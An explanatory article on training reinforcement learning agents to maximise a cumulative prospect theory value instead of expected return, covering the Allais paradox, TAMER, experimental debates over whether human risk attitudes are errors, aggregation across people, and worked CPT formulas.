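# Human-centred reinforcement learning: training agents on a model of human judgement instead of expected return

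## Replacing expected return with a model of human judgement

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Standard methods train it to make the average total reward as large as possible. Human-centred reinforcement learning replaces this target with a prediction of how people would value the whole range of results that the agent's behaviour might bring. *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2015), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2016, defined the problem as controlling a system so that its long-term outcomes match the preferences of one or more people as closely as possible.

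The paper's running example, a city's traffic lights, also illustrates the vocabulary. The state is the length of the queue in each lane and the time since each lane's light turned red. An action is a choice of which lights to turn green together. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may be random. For example, when the queue to the north is long, the controller might give the north a green light nine times in ten. Suppose the agent loses one unit of reward for every minute a driver waits. The return is the total reward over one run, here one driver's trip across town on one morning, so a ten-minute delay gives a return of −10. The return varies from morning to morning because traffic varies and the policy may be random. The expected return is the average of all possible returns, weighted by their probabilities.

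Under one policy, the driver loses ten minutes every morning. Under another, she loses eight minutes on nine mornings out of ten and 28 minutes on the tenth. Both policies have an expected return of −10, so a standard agent ranks them equally, but a commuter who has to be at her desk by nine probably has a reason to prefer one.

The human-centred objective leaves the roads, the delays and the reward per minute exactly as they were. Only the last step changes, in which the spread of possible returns becomes a single number for the agent to maximise. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, compare three ways of taking that step. With $X$ for the return, they are:

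- expected return, $\mathbb{E}[X]$
- expected utility, $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$, where $u$ is a curve that turns each return into felt value
- the CPT value, $\mathbb{C}(X)$

CPT is cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 to describe how people choose between gambles. It treats outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, gives each its own utility curve, and replaces the stated probabilities with the weights people seem to act on. *Stochastic optimization in a cumulative prospect theory framework*, by Jie, Prashanth and colleagues, shows that the CPT value equals the expected return when the curves are straight lines of equal slope and the weights equal the probabilities. Expected return is therefore a special case of the CPT value, and anything distinctive in the trained agent's behaviour comes from the utility curves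 and weights that its designers chose.

The same substitution works outside full reinforcement learning, in bandit problems, where the learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs. *Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits* (2026) ranks the options by a CPT value instead of their mean payoff.

### Why a utility curve is not enough

Expected utility is an older and simpler way than CPT to represent attitudes to risk. It transforms the outcomes but leaves the probabilities unchanged. For instance, each of the driver's delays could be scored as minus its square, so that long delays count disproportionately. The steady policy then scores −100, which is better than the variable policy's −(0.9 × 64 + 0.1 × 784), or −136. If a utility function of this kind could capture what people want, a builder would not need CPT.

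The standard argument that no curve can is a puzzle the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, using sums of money. Prashanth and colleagues restate it for traffic lights, with throughput (vehicles reaching their destination per unit of time) as the outcome. They describe four policies:

| Policy | Throughput, with its probability | Average throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 for certain | 1,000 |
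| 2 | 10,000 (10%), 1,000 (89%), 100 (1%) | 1,891 |
| 3 | 1,000 (11%), 100 (89%) | 199 |
| 4 | 10,000 (10%), 100 (90%) | 1,090 |

Offered 1 or 2, people usually take 1, the sure thing. Offered 3 or 4, they usually take 4. Suppose a person who makes both choices is maximising the expectation of some utility function $u$. The preference for Policy 1 means that

$$u(1000) > 0.1\,u(10000) + 0.89\,u(1000) + 0.01\,u(100),$$

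and subtracting $0.89\,u(1000)$ from both sides leaves

$$0.11\,u(1000) > 0.1\,u(10000) + 0.01\,u(100).$$

The preference for Policy 4 means that

$$0.9\,u(100) + 0.1\,u(10000) > 0.89\,u(100) + 0.11\,u(1000),$$

and subtracting $0.89\,u(100)$ from both sides leaves

$$0.11\,u(1000) < 0.1\,u(10000) + 0.01\,u(100).$$

The two results contradict each other. The derivation holds for any shape of $u$, so no utility curve fits both choices.

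In the table, Policies 1 and 2 share an 89% chance of a throughput of 1,000. Changing that shared throughput to 100 turns Policy 1 into Policy 3 and Policy 2 into Policy 4. Under expected utility, a part that both options share cannot affect which is better, but it evidently affects which one people prefer, because in the first pair it makes one of the options certain.

Repairing the reward also fails. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, on which expected utility rests: preferences can be expressed as the expectation of some numerical score if and only if they obey four axioms. The paper treats whole histories of a run as the outcomes, so the theorem covers even a reward that depends on everything the agent has seen and done. The Allais choices break the independence axiom, the rule about shared parts. They are therefore a counterexample to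 what *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the reward hypothesis, the view that "all goals can be well thought of in terms of reward maximization", at least if human preferences of this sort count as goals. Counting "100, after turning down a certain 1,000" as a different outcome from a plain 100 would avoid the violation, but the reward would then have to depend on an option the agent never took.

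CPT avoids the contradiction because it can give equal steps in probability different weights. With the median weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains, raising a probability from 99% to 100% adds about nine percentage points of decision weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds less than one.

All this rules out expected utility as a description of people who choose as Allais supposed, but it gives much weaker support for replacing it with CPT. Prashanth and colleagues take the human choices from the literature on money gambles and test no drivers. Drivers also don't see throughput, as a traffic engineer does (the paper's own simulations use delay). CPT doesn't reproduce the pattern automatically either. With the median utility curve, the median weights and a reference point of zero throughput, Policy 2 has a CPT value of about 940 and Policy 1 about 440, so an agent maximising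 CPT value would pick Policy 2, as would one maximising the plain average. To reverse that with the same weights, the utility curve would have to rise less than half as much between 1,000 and 10,000 as between 100 and 1,000. CPT allows the common pair of choices, but whether it predicts them depends on its parameters.

### The loop

Prashanth and colleagues draw the arrangement as a loop, whose parts they label world, agent, reward and CPT in the slides for their ICML talk. The agent controls the traffic lights using its current policy, and the road network produces delays in response. The human model combines the delays from many runs into one number, a prediction of how people would value travelling under that policy. A learning rule then adjusts the policy in the direction that seems to raise this number, and the loop repeats.

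This loop uses the model in place of real commuters throughout. If the model is wrong about them, nothing in the loop will correct it. The slides list a crowdsourcing experiment to validate CPT as future work.

The human value is also hard to learn from because it depends on the policy's whole distribution of results. How heavily a 28-minute delay on one morning should count depends on how rare such mornings are under the current policy, and the learner must sample many mornings to find out. So although the learner receives a reward at every step, it gets the human valuation only after a batch of complete runs.

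An ICML reviewer objected strongly to calling this approach reinforcement learning and thought "active learning" a better name. The 2016 algorithm tries a setting of the policy, observes several random results and tries another setting, without using the sequence of decisions in between. In the later journal version, Jie and colleagues present the problem as stochastic optimisation, the general task of tuning a system with random outcomes. The reviewer's objection is fair to the algorithm but doesn't apply to the objective, because Lepel and Barakat maximise the same CPT value with a method that uses the individual actions within each run.

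### The other meaning of the term

Other researchers use "human-centred reinforcement learning" for agents that learn from a person's live ratings. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) uses the term this way, and a 2019 survey by Guangliang Li and colleagues has it as its title. The best-known early system of this kind is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement).

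Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people watch a TAMER agent and press one key for approval and another for disapproval. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained agents to get a simulated car up a steep hill. The agent fits a model that predicts the trainer's rating of each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It ignores the environment's own reward, and it doesn't add up future ratings, because an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before pressing the key. By their third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Other methods needed many more games to learn, though the best of them eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines.

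Both approaches include a model of a person, but they differ in where the reward signal comes from and what the model predicts. TAMER's model learns from a human trainer's feedback to predict her approval of a particular action. In the 2016 sense, the reward comes from the environment, and the model predicts how a person would value an uncertain total. A TAMER trainer watching the traffic controller could show displeasure at a badly timed red light, but her key presses would not explicitly show how she weighs a 1% chance of gridlock against a slightly faster trip on all the other mornings.

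TAMER can teach behaviour for which nobody has written a reward, but a person must watch and rate the agent. A CPT agent needs a measurable outcome, such as minutes of delay, but once it has the human model it can train in simulation without further human input. The ratings approach has since grown into reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann et al., 2025) traces this method from control and robotics to the reward models used to train language models. Lepel and Barakat suggest that a builder could combine the two approaches by starting with a CPT objective and refining it with human feedback.

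### What a builder has to decide

Before building a traffic controller in the 2016 sense, a designer must decide whose judgement it should serve. An ICML reviewer asked whether the main use was to model the average preference of a population, as with traffic lights, or that of one particular user, as with driving directions. Prashanth and colleagues take the first approach. They apply the same curves to everyone, compute a CPT value for each route through the network, and weight it by the route's share of road users.

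Training on a human model also requires choosing the model's form and deciding where its numbers come from. The same reviewer found CPT "much more idiosyncratic and less universal" than expected utility, and knew of at least one earlier attempt to apply it to sequential decision-making that was never published because the researchers could not settle this. Lepel and Barakat assume that CPT's curves are known from domain experts, surveys or earlier behavioural studies.

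The designer must choose the reference point separately, since it determines what counts as a loss. For the traffic lights, Prashanth and colleagues use the delay under ordinary pre-timed signals. Lepel and Barakat give the example of an agent that helps a doctor manage a patient's chronic pain. A treatment that lowers the pain from 7 to 5 removes the entire loss if the patient's reference level is 5, but if that level is 3, the pain is still two points above what feels normal to the patient.

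Next, the builder must choose whether to apply the model once, to the total reward of a run, or to apply it again at every step. Prashanth and colleagues apply it to the total. This is convenient, but the reviewer pointed out that a policy produces a sequence of rewards, that people's preferences over sequences can shift over time, and that the paper gave no reason for ignoring such shifts.

The builder turns to computation only at this point. The CPT value depends on the entire distribution of returns, including rare outcomes to which the model may give extra weight, so the builder needs a way to estimate it from a limited number of runs. The builder then needs a training method that can handle an objective that doesn't break down into a sum of step-by-step averages.

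Last, the builder needs to test the agent, and the obvious way is to compare CPT values. By that measure, the agent in the 2016 traffic simulations beat agents trained on average delay and on expected utility. A second ICML reviewer objected that this was no surprise, since the other agents had been trained on other objectives. Finding out whether the agent serves road users better requires asking them.

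## Choosing whose judgement counts, and whether to keep its biases

A human decision model can score travel times, either for one driver or for everyone on the road. It can also forecast what drivers will do, such as how many will abandon the ring road after one bad jam. The forecast gives the traffic controller better information, but its goal is still to minimise average delay. Using the model's scores changes that goal, so the builder has to ask whether the agent should reproduce judgements that may be mistaken.

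### Predicting people without sharing their tastes

Robots that work alongside people often predict their actions with a "noisily rational" model, in which a person usually takes the action with the highest expected reward but occasionally makes a mistake. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) used cumulative prospect theory (CPT) instead. Their robots predicted human actions more accurately, and the human-robot teams performed better.

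In a paper for the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), Mason Smith and Wenlong Zhang tested what happens when a robot misjudges its partner's attitude to risk. They trained one robot policy for cautious partners and another for risk-seeking ones. Then 38 people each played seven risky pursuit games with a robot whose model of them was either right or wrong. When the model was wrong, the teams earned less reward and completed fewer tasks, and the players trusted the robot less. Teams with a cautious player also took more risks when the robot treated that player as risk-seeking. Smith and Zhang induced caution by telling players that a large penalty was likely, so they varied people's beliefs about the odds more than their attitudes to known risks.

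In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulate two-player games in which humans follow prospect theory and AI agents maximise expected utility. One application they suggest is network defence against human attackers. A defence system can exploit an attacker's tendency to overrate a 1% chance of success, but it would gain nothing by overrating that chance itself.

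The best model for predicting human judgement is the most accurate one, including any biases in that judgement. Accuracy is no longer enough when the model becomes the agent's objective.

### What people choose and what is good for them

CPT describes how people choose. Prashanth and colleagues attribute people's departures from expected utility partly to emotional and cognitive biases, and then have the agent maximise a formula that contains them. Kahneman and Tversky were warier in their 1979 paper on prospect theory, where they expected these departures to have "normatively unacceptable consequences", as Wakker (2025) points out in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*. Kahneman and Tversky added that people normally correct such anomalies once they notice them. A commuter may never get the chance to correct an anomaly that is built into the traffic lights.

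*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) describes the gap between choice and benefit using two terms. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a choice, which can be inferred from what people pick. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels while it lasts. The two can differ even without risk. In an experiment the paper discusses, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. When asked which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and some extra.

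A CPT value estimates decision utility, so training on it should produce results that people would choose in advance. Showing that those results make people better off requires separate evidence.

There is still a serious case for deferring to people's attitudes to risk. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) divides a decision into parts that can each go wrong. A person may misunderstand the options, fail to find the best one by her own standards, or have the wrong standards. Evidence can expose a misunderstanding and sometimes a failed search, but it is hard to say what evidence could show that someone who made neither mistake should have wanted something else. In the paper's example of sugary drinks, an observer can show that a drinker is ignorant of the health risks, but has no further fact with which to refute her if she knows them all and still thinks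 the pleasure is worth it.

The same goes for a commuter who would accept two extra minutes every day to avoid a rare half-hour delay. She is judging the whole spread of outcomes, and nothing obliges her to rank spreads by their average. Bernheim and colleagues also want a high standard of proof before anyone overrules a free choice. But this defence covers only choices that people understood, so a large part of the philosophical dispute becomes a factual question about whether the choices behind prospect theory express tastes or come from people getting the problem wrong.

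### Gambles with the risk removed

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to find out by removing the risk from standard gambles. He described each gamble as a set of 100 boxes, for example 90 boxes holding $25 and ten holding nothing. Under the lottery rule, the participant received the contents of one box opened at random, which is a 90% chance of $25. Under the "mirror" rule, the participant received the total of all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain, so valuing the mirror at any other amount is a mistake. Each person valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, mostly by choosing between the set of boxes and a rising list of sure amounts.

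The lotteries gave the familiar results. People overrated small chances and underrated large ones, for both gains and losses, which psychologists call the fourfold pattern. They also wanted a possible gain of one and a half to two times the possible loss before they would take a fifty-fifty bet.

The mirrors gave nearly the same results as the lotteries. By Oprea's measure, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who deviated most in the direction prospect theory predicts on lotteries also tended to do so on mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. About 59% of participants showed the pattern at least as strongly in mirrors as in lotteries, while 14% showed it in lotteries alone.

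Oprea argues that people find it laborious to value anything with many parts, so they use shortcuts whose errors happen to follow the pattern prospect theory describes. Using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so he attributes the errors more to the effort of setting up the problem than to the arithmetic. He concludes that policy designers should not accommodate the pattern.

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed his data in 2025, and Simonsohn set out their case on the blog Data Colada. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions in the instructions. Among those who made none, the median price of a mirror was its exact worth, while the median price of a lottery followed prospect theory. Participants were also incoherent more often than in earlier studies, with 21% here, against about 3% before,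 giving answers such as a higher price for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance.

Careless answers can look like probability weighting. If the price list runs from nothing to $25, a person who answers at random will on average overprice a $2.50 mirror and underprice a $22.50 one. Someone careless with mirrors is probably careless with lotteries too, which would also produce the correlation.

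Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the critics got their result by switching from means to medians. Among the same quarter of participants, who made no errors, the mean price of the mirrors in every task still differed from their worth in the direction prospect theory predicts. He also defended the comprehension questions as training. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before moving on, and error rates on the mirror questions fell by more than half. Participants who made more errors also showed more of the pattern in lotteries, where confusing a mirror with a lottery cannot be the cause.

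That last argument is a good reason to doubt that participants confused the two payment rules, but a weaker reason to doubt that they were careless, because carelessness would affect both kinds of task. A minority of careless answers also moves a mean much more than a median, and even in the error-free quarter 12.4% of participants gave incoherent prices. The means that Oprea defends therefore can't distinguish a systematic shortcut from noise.

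The newest evidence supports his critics. Bernheim and colleagues ran experiments with more than 4,000 people. For each task in the main experiment, participants filled in a table of the possible payments and their probabilities, which showed who had understood the task. In the risky tasks, they chose between, for instance, a sure sum and a chance of $30. The sums were set so that someone maximising the average payment would take the safe option half the time, but participants took it 74% of the time. Those who had filled in the table correctly took it slightly more often than those who hadn't (75% against 67%), so misunderstanding the gamble doesn't explain the caution.

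In the riskless versions, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, written as a formula. People again favoured the "safe" option, but much less so if they understood that there was no risk. Most of the resemblance between the two kinds of task came from people who mistook the riskless tasks for gambles. If people simply apply their ordinary attitude to risk where there is none, their errors in those tasks are not evidence against that attitude.

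Bernheim and colleagues' experiments only partly match Oprea's study. They tested caution over small stakes and the common ratio effect, a relative of the Allais puzzle in which people take more risk when the chances of winning in both options fall by the same proportion. They didn't test the fourfold pattern or loss aversion. Their tables also failed to detect many objectively wrong choices in the riskless tasks, so the risky choices may contain undetected errors too. The experiments weaken one argument that human risk attitudes are mistakes, but they don't show that the attitudes are sound.

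Wakker accepts that the pattern can appear without risk, but thinks Oprea draws the wrong conclusion from it. Kahneman and Tversky derived prospect theory from general facts about perception, such as the way people judge brightness or temperature against what they are used to. They expected similar distortions outside gambling and never held that these were rational. On this view the mirrors, if better experiments bear them out, support prospect theory as a description and confirm that Kahneman and Tversky were right not to recommend it.

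### What each reading implies for an agent

An agent that invests for a client might maximise her CPT value, using the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. It would weight a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 10,000 at about 1.4%, fourteen times the actual probability. It would therefore value the gamble the same as a certain 81, although the gamble pays 10 on average.

If Oprea is right, the client would pay 81 because valuing the gamble properly was too much trouble, and the agent has copied her shortcut even though the calculation is trivial for it. Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable when a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's goals and a perfect ability to optimise would choose differently. A well-trained agent is supposed to be roughly that planner. If the agent applied the shortcut to one investment after another, the client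 would lose 70 on average each time it gave up a sure 80 for such a gamble.

If the client's price expresses a taste, the agent has no such ground for overruling her. It would still be sensible to show her the arithmetic before building her price into software, because the experiments show at most that people who understand a gamble behave this way, not that they would want an agent to do so for them. Part of the attraction may also be hoping for the prize, which a client who never hears about the gamble can't do.

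A third option follows Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), who treated probability weighting and loss aversion as biases and used prospect theory to remove them from people's choices. The builder fits the full CPT model to the client, discards those two parts, and has the agent maximise expected utility with the remaining utility curve. Fitting requires the full model because a client who refuses a gamble due to distorted probabilities would otherwise look like one who cares little for large gains. The method assumes that the utility curve reflects the client's tastes and that the rest is error, which choice data alone can't establish.

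For probability weighting, this third course looks like the better default. A builder who departs from it should have some evidence that the people concerned still want rare events to count for more than their probability, even when they know the odds.

### Does CPT protect against errors in the probabilities?

Prashanth and colleagues give another reason for using CPT, unrelated to respecting people's preferences. Suppose stock A gains 10,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise nothing, while stock B gains 11 for certain. An agent maximising the average gain picks B, because A's average is 10. But if the true probability is 0.002, A's average is 20, so a tiny error in the probability has led the agent to the wrong choice. They argue that CPT "can account for modeling errors" because it inflates low probabilities.

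The claim is easy to check. The agent that maximises the average switches at a probability of 11/10,000, or 0.0011. With the 1992 parameters, the CPT agent switches where

$$w(p)\times 10000^{0.88} = 11^{0.88},$$

where $w$ is the probability weighting function for gains. This requires a decision weight of about 0.0025, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.00005, or one chance in 18,000. The CPT agent therefore picks A at both 0.001 and 0.002, and the reversal in the example disappears. But it reappears lower down. At an estimated probability of 0.00005 the agent picks B, and at 0.0001 it picks A. A doubling of the probability reverses the decision, just as before.

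The new switching point is also in a worse place. Around 0.0011, the two stocks are worth nearly the same on average, so an agent loses little if a small error makes it choose the wrong one. But at 0.0001, the CPT agent prefers stock A, which is worth 1 on average, to a sure 11.

CPT changes which kind of error matters. Doubling the probability from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles A's average but raises its decision weight by only about half, so the CPT agent responds less to proportional errors. It responds more to absolute errors, because near 0.001 a small increase in the probability raises the decision weight by between eight and nine times that amount.

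Inflating the probabilities of rare events helps when the builder's model understates a rare danger, such as gridlock. But the formula also inflates the probabilities of rare prizes, which makes matters worse when the model already overstates them. A builder who suspects that gridlock is more likely than the simulator makes it can instead raise only that probability.

### Caution that expected return produces by itself

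Some behaviour that looks like prospect theory can arise without a human model. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) studies an agent that maximises ordinary expected reward, with each later step counting slightly less. The agent has a stock of something, such as money, and the run ends for good if the stock reaches zero. In one setting, a safe action adds 1 to the stock, while a risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise removes 30, for a gain of 5.1 on average. The best policy still takes the safe action over a stretch of 30 units near zero, because a loss there would end the run.

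When the stock shrinks on average whatever the agent does, the best policy reverses. In Chen's example, the safe action loses 16, and the risky one gains 30 with probability 0.4 or loses 50, an average loss of 18. Within 16 units of zero, the safe action means certain ruin, so the agent gambles. It is cautious when the stock is growing and takes risks when it is shrinking, much as people do with gains and losses according to prospect theory.

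Loss aversion appears as well. Far from ruin, the danger still takes a little off the reward the agent can expect. With wins and losses of equal size, each win multiplies this shortfall by some factor $z$ below 1, and each loss divides it by $z$. A loss therefore hurts $1/z$ times as much as a win helps, with $z$ given by

$$\beta\left[pz + \frac{1-p}{z}\right] = 1,$$

where $p$ is the probability of winning and $\beta$ the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. With $p = 0.65$ and $\beta = 0.95$, the ratio is 2.14, close to the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for people. Not much hangs on the closeness, since the ratio runs from 1.55 to 4.34 as $p$ goes from 0.55 to 0.80. The shortfall itself also fades with distance, and far from ruin the agent takes the risky action anyway.

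Chen's model makes it more plausible that people acquired some of their caution in situations where a bad loss could ruin them, and carried it over to bets where it can't. Chen doesn't claim to explain human behaviour, though, and the model has no probability weighting, framing or reference point. If people did acquire caution this way, a builder would have reason to check whether a task carries a risk of ruin before copying human caution into the agent. If a commuter could lose her job by arriving late, the simulator should include that loss, and an agent maximising expected return will protect her from it. Adding loss aversion would count the danger twice. In a system where no outcome is irreversible, loss aversion copied from people would have no ruin to prevent.

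### An average of many people or one typical person

An agent that serves several people needs a rule for combining their valuations. Suppose the controller can give ten commuters either a steady ten-minute delay or a variable one that lasts seven minutes on nine mornings out of ten and 27 minutes on the other. The variable delay averages nine minutes, so the seven commuters who go by the average prefer it. The other three have to clock in on time, and for them the variable delay is as bad as a steady 15-minute delay.

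The ten valuations of the variable delay average 10.8 minutes, so a controller that uses the average chooses the steady delay. A controller that models the median commuter chooses the variable delay, as would a majority vote. Averaging lets a minority with a lot at stake outweigh a majority that cares only a little, while modelling the median commuter leaves the minority out.

Averaging people's valuations requires a common unit. If a builder multiplies one commuter's utility curves by ten, the model predicts the same choices for her, but she counts ten times as much in the total. Converting each valuation into an equivalent certain delay, as in the example, removes this arbitrariness but assumes that a minute of delay matters equally to everyone.

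Builders sometimes compromise by averaging people's parameters and treating the result as one person. Because the weighting function is curved, the result can resemble nobody. Suppose half the population has the 1992 weighting function for gains, with a parameter of 0.61, and the other half takes probabilities at face value, with a parameter of 1. On average, the population gives a one-in-a-thousand chance a weight of 0.77%, while a person with the average parameter, 0.805, gives it 0.38%, about half as much.

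Oprea and his critics were also disagreeing about whose judgement counts when they argued over means and medians. The median is barely affected by a few extreme answers, which is useful if those answers are careless but not if they come from the three commuters who have to clock in. A route planner can avoid the problem by modelling each driver separately, if it has enough data on each, but a traffic light has to show the same signal to everyone in the queue.

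## Writing the human model down

A choice between two small bets illustrates every part of cumulative prospect theory (CPT). *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who finds a coupon that can be used for one of two bets. The safe bet costs nothing extra and pays €20 with probability 95%. The risky bet costs an extra €5 and, after that fee, results in a gain of €50 with probability 51%, no change with probability 5% or a loss of €5 with probability 44%. The safe bet is worth €19 on average and the risky one €23.30, but according to Brihaye and colleagues, most people choose the safe one.

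### Reference point and utility

For the coupon, the obvious reference point, $x_0$, is the money the finder had before she played, so $x_0 = 0$. The two utility functions apply to the distance from it:

$$u^+(x) = (x - x_0)^{\alpha} \ \text{ for gains}, \qquad u^-(x) = \lambda\,(x_0 - x)^{\beta} \ \text{ for losses.}$$

Both are positive, and the model subtracts the second. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) fitted these curves to the choices of 25 graduate students and found a median exponent of 0.88 for both gains and losses, and a median $\lambda$ of 2.25.

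An exponent below 1 means that each further euro matters slightly less than the last. A gain of €20 has a utility of 13.96 and a gain of €50 has 31.27, which is 2.2 times the utility for 2.5 times the money. For losses, the same exponent favours taking risks, because the second €5 lost hurts less than the first. The multiplier $\lambda$ represents loss aversion, so winning €5 adds 4.12 while losing €5 subtracts 9.27.

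A practical advantage of equal exponents is that the ranking of policies doesn't depend on the unit of measurement. If the builder of a traffic controller switches from minutes to seconds, every utility is multiplied by the same factor. With unequal exponents, the switch would change the weight of losses relative to gains.

### Probability weighting

The weighting functions, $w^+$ for gains and $w^-$ for losses, both rise from 0 at impossibility to 1 at certainty. Tversky and Kahneman used

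$$w^+(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

for gains, with a median $\gamma$ of 0.61, and the same formula for losses with a median parameter $\delta$ of 0.69. These values give the following weights:

| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 13.2% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 42.1% | 45.4% |
| 95% | 79.3% | 85.0% |
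| 99% | 91.2% | 94.5% |

The curve is steep near both ends and shallow in the middle. Tversky and Kahneman explain this shape, like that of the utility curves, by the principle that people notice a change most when it is near a boundary. Probability has two boundaries, impossibility and certainty.

The main alternative, which the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998, is

$$w(p) = \exp\left(-(-\ln p)^{\eta}\right), \qquad 0 < \eta < 1.$$

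Prelec's curve has a similar shape to Tversky and Kahneman's, and it leaves a probability of about 37% unchanged whatever the value of $\eta$. But a builder can't reuse a parameter value from one formula in the other, because at 0.61, Prelec's curve gives a one-in-a-thousand chance a weight of 3.9%, while Tversky and Kahneman's gives it 1.4%.

For rare events, the choice of formula is partly a guess. Tversky and Kahneman say theirs is a good approximation for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and they tested none below 1%. An agent trained over thousands of runs will meet many outcomes rarer than 1%. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it, which no smooth curve of this kind can represent.

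### Why the weights act on cumulative probabilities

The original prospect theory of 1979 applied the weighting function to each outcome's own probability. This does little harm with two or three outcomes, but the return of a reinforcement learning agent can take hundreds of values. In *Original and Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Fennema and Wakker (1997) use a gamble with twenty equally likely outcomes, from −10 to 180 in steps of 10, to show the problem. Each outcome has a probability of 5%, and people overweight probabilities that small, so the original rule overweights every outcome.

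The original rule violates stochastic dominance, the requirement that moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones must never make an option less attractive. With the 1992 curves, it scores the gamble at about 126 and a certain 180 at 96.5, so it ranks a gamble that pays at most 180, and usually far less, above a certain 180. Prashanth and colleagues repeat the example and also say that it violates stochastic dominance, but the reason they give is that the gamble scores more than its average of 85. Preferring a gamble to its average is only a taste for risk, which stochastic dominance allows.

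Kahneman and Tversky formulated the 1979 theory for gambles with at most two non-zero outcomes, and they assumed that people discard obviously dominated options before weighing the rest. A learning algorithm has no such step, so its formula must never rank a dominated option above the one that dominates it.

CPT achieves this by ranking the outcomes first. For a gain, the decision weight is the weighted probability of doing at least that well, minus the weighted probability of doing strictly better. For a loss, the count runs from the other end: the weighted probability of doing at least that badly, minus that of doing strictly worse. With distinct outcomes $x_1 < \dots < x_K$, the CPT value is

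$$\mathbb{C}(X) = \sum_{x_i > x_0} u^+(x_i)\left[w^+(P(X \ge x_i)) - w^+(P(X > x_i))\right] - \sum_{x_i < x_0} u^-(x_i)\left[w^-(P(X \le x_i)) - w^-(P(X < x_i))\right].$$

In the twenty-outcome gamble, the prize of 180 now gets a weight of 13.2%, but the mid-range prize of 100 gets $w^+(0.45) - w^+(0.40)$, or 2.5%, half its probability. Only the extreme outcomes get more weight than their probability. The gamble's value falls from 126 to about 40, the same as the value of a guaranteed 66.

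Prashanth and colleagues subtract the loss part in the integral form of the CPT value but add it in the sum, so $u^-$ has to be positive in the integral and negative in the sum. An agent trained on the sum with a positive $u^-$ would seek losses.

The integral covers returns that vary continuously:

$$\mathbb{C}(X) = \int_0^{\infty} w^+\left(P(u^+(X) > z)\right)dz - \int_0^{\infty} w^-\left(P(u^-(X) > z)\right)dz.$$

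The average of a non-negative quantity equals the area under the curve that gives its probability of exceeding each value $z$. CPT applies a weighting function to these probabilities before computing the area. In the safe bet, the chance of a utility above $z$ is 95% until $z$ reaches 13.96 and zero from there on. CPT weights the 95% as 0.793, so the area is $0.793 \times 13.96$.

The integral also shows why dominance holds. If one policy has at least as good a chance as another of exceeding every threshold, its gain curve is nowhere lower and its loss curve nowhere higher, and increasing weighting functions preserve that order. When returns have very long tails, bending the probabilities can make the area infinite even though the average is finite. Prashanth and colleagues give the example of a utility that exceeds $z$ with probability $1/z^2$, combined with the weighting function $p^{1/3}$.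 This can't happen when rewards are bounded and runs have limited length.

A formula can behave well without describing how people weigh outcomes. Fennema and Wakker reanalysed an experiment by the psychologist Lola Lopes, in which 42 students chose which ticket in a 21-ticket lottery to upgrade by $100. They conclude that the results rule out the original formula, whatever its weighting curve, and fit the cumulative one. The evidence from simpler gambles is more even. *Composition rules in original and cumulative prospect theory* used curves estimated on two-outcome gambles to predict the prices people put on three-outcome gambles. Both versions predicted very well overall, though the cumulative one's predictions were slightly too low and the original's slightly too high. The main reason to use cumulative weights in an agent is that they respect dominance.

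### The coupon bet, worked through

With the 1992 medians and a reference point of zero, the safe bet scores

$$w^+(0.95) \times 20^{0.88} = 0.793 \times 13.96 = 11.07.$$

The risky bet has a gain and a loss:

$$w^+(0.51) \times 50^{0.88} - w^-(0.44) \times 2.25 \times 5^{0.88} = 0.426 \times 31.27 - 0.417 \times 9.27 = 9.45.$$

The safe bet ranks higher. Brihaye and colleagues report 10.19 for the risky bet, which differs from the value here even though their appendix lists the same parameters, but the ranking is the same with either figure. The two weights in the risky bet can add up to 0.84 instead of 1 because gains and losses have separate weighting functions.

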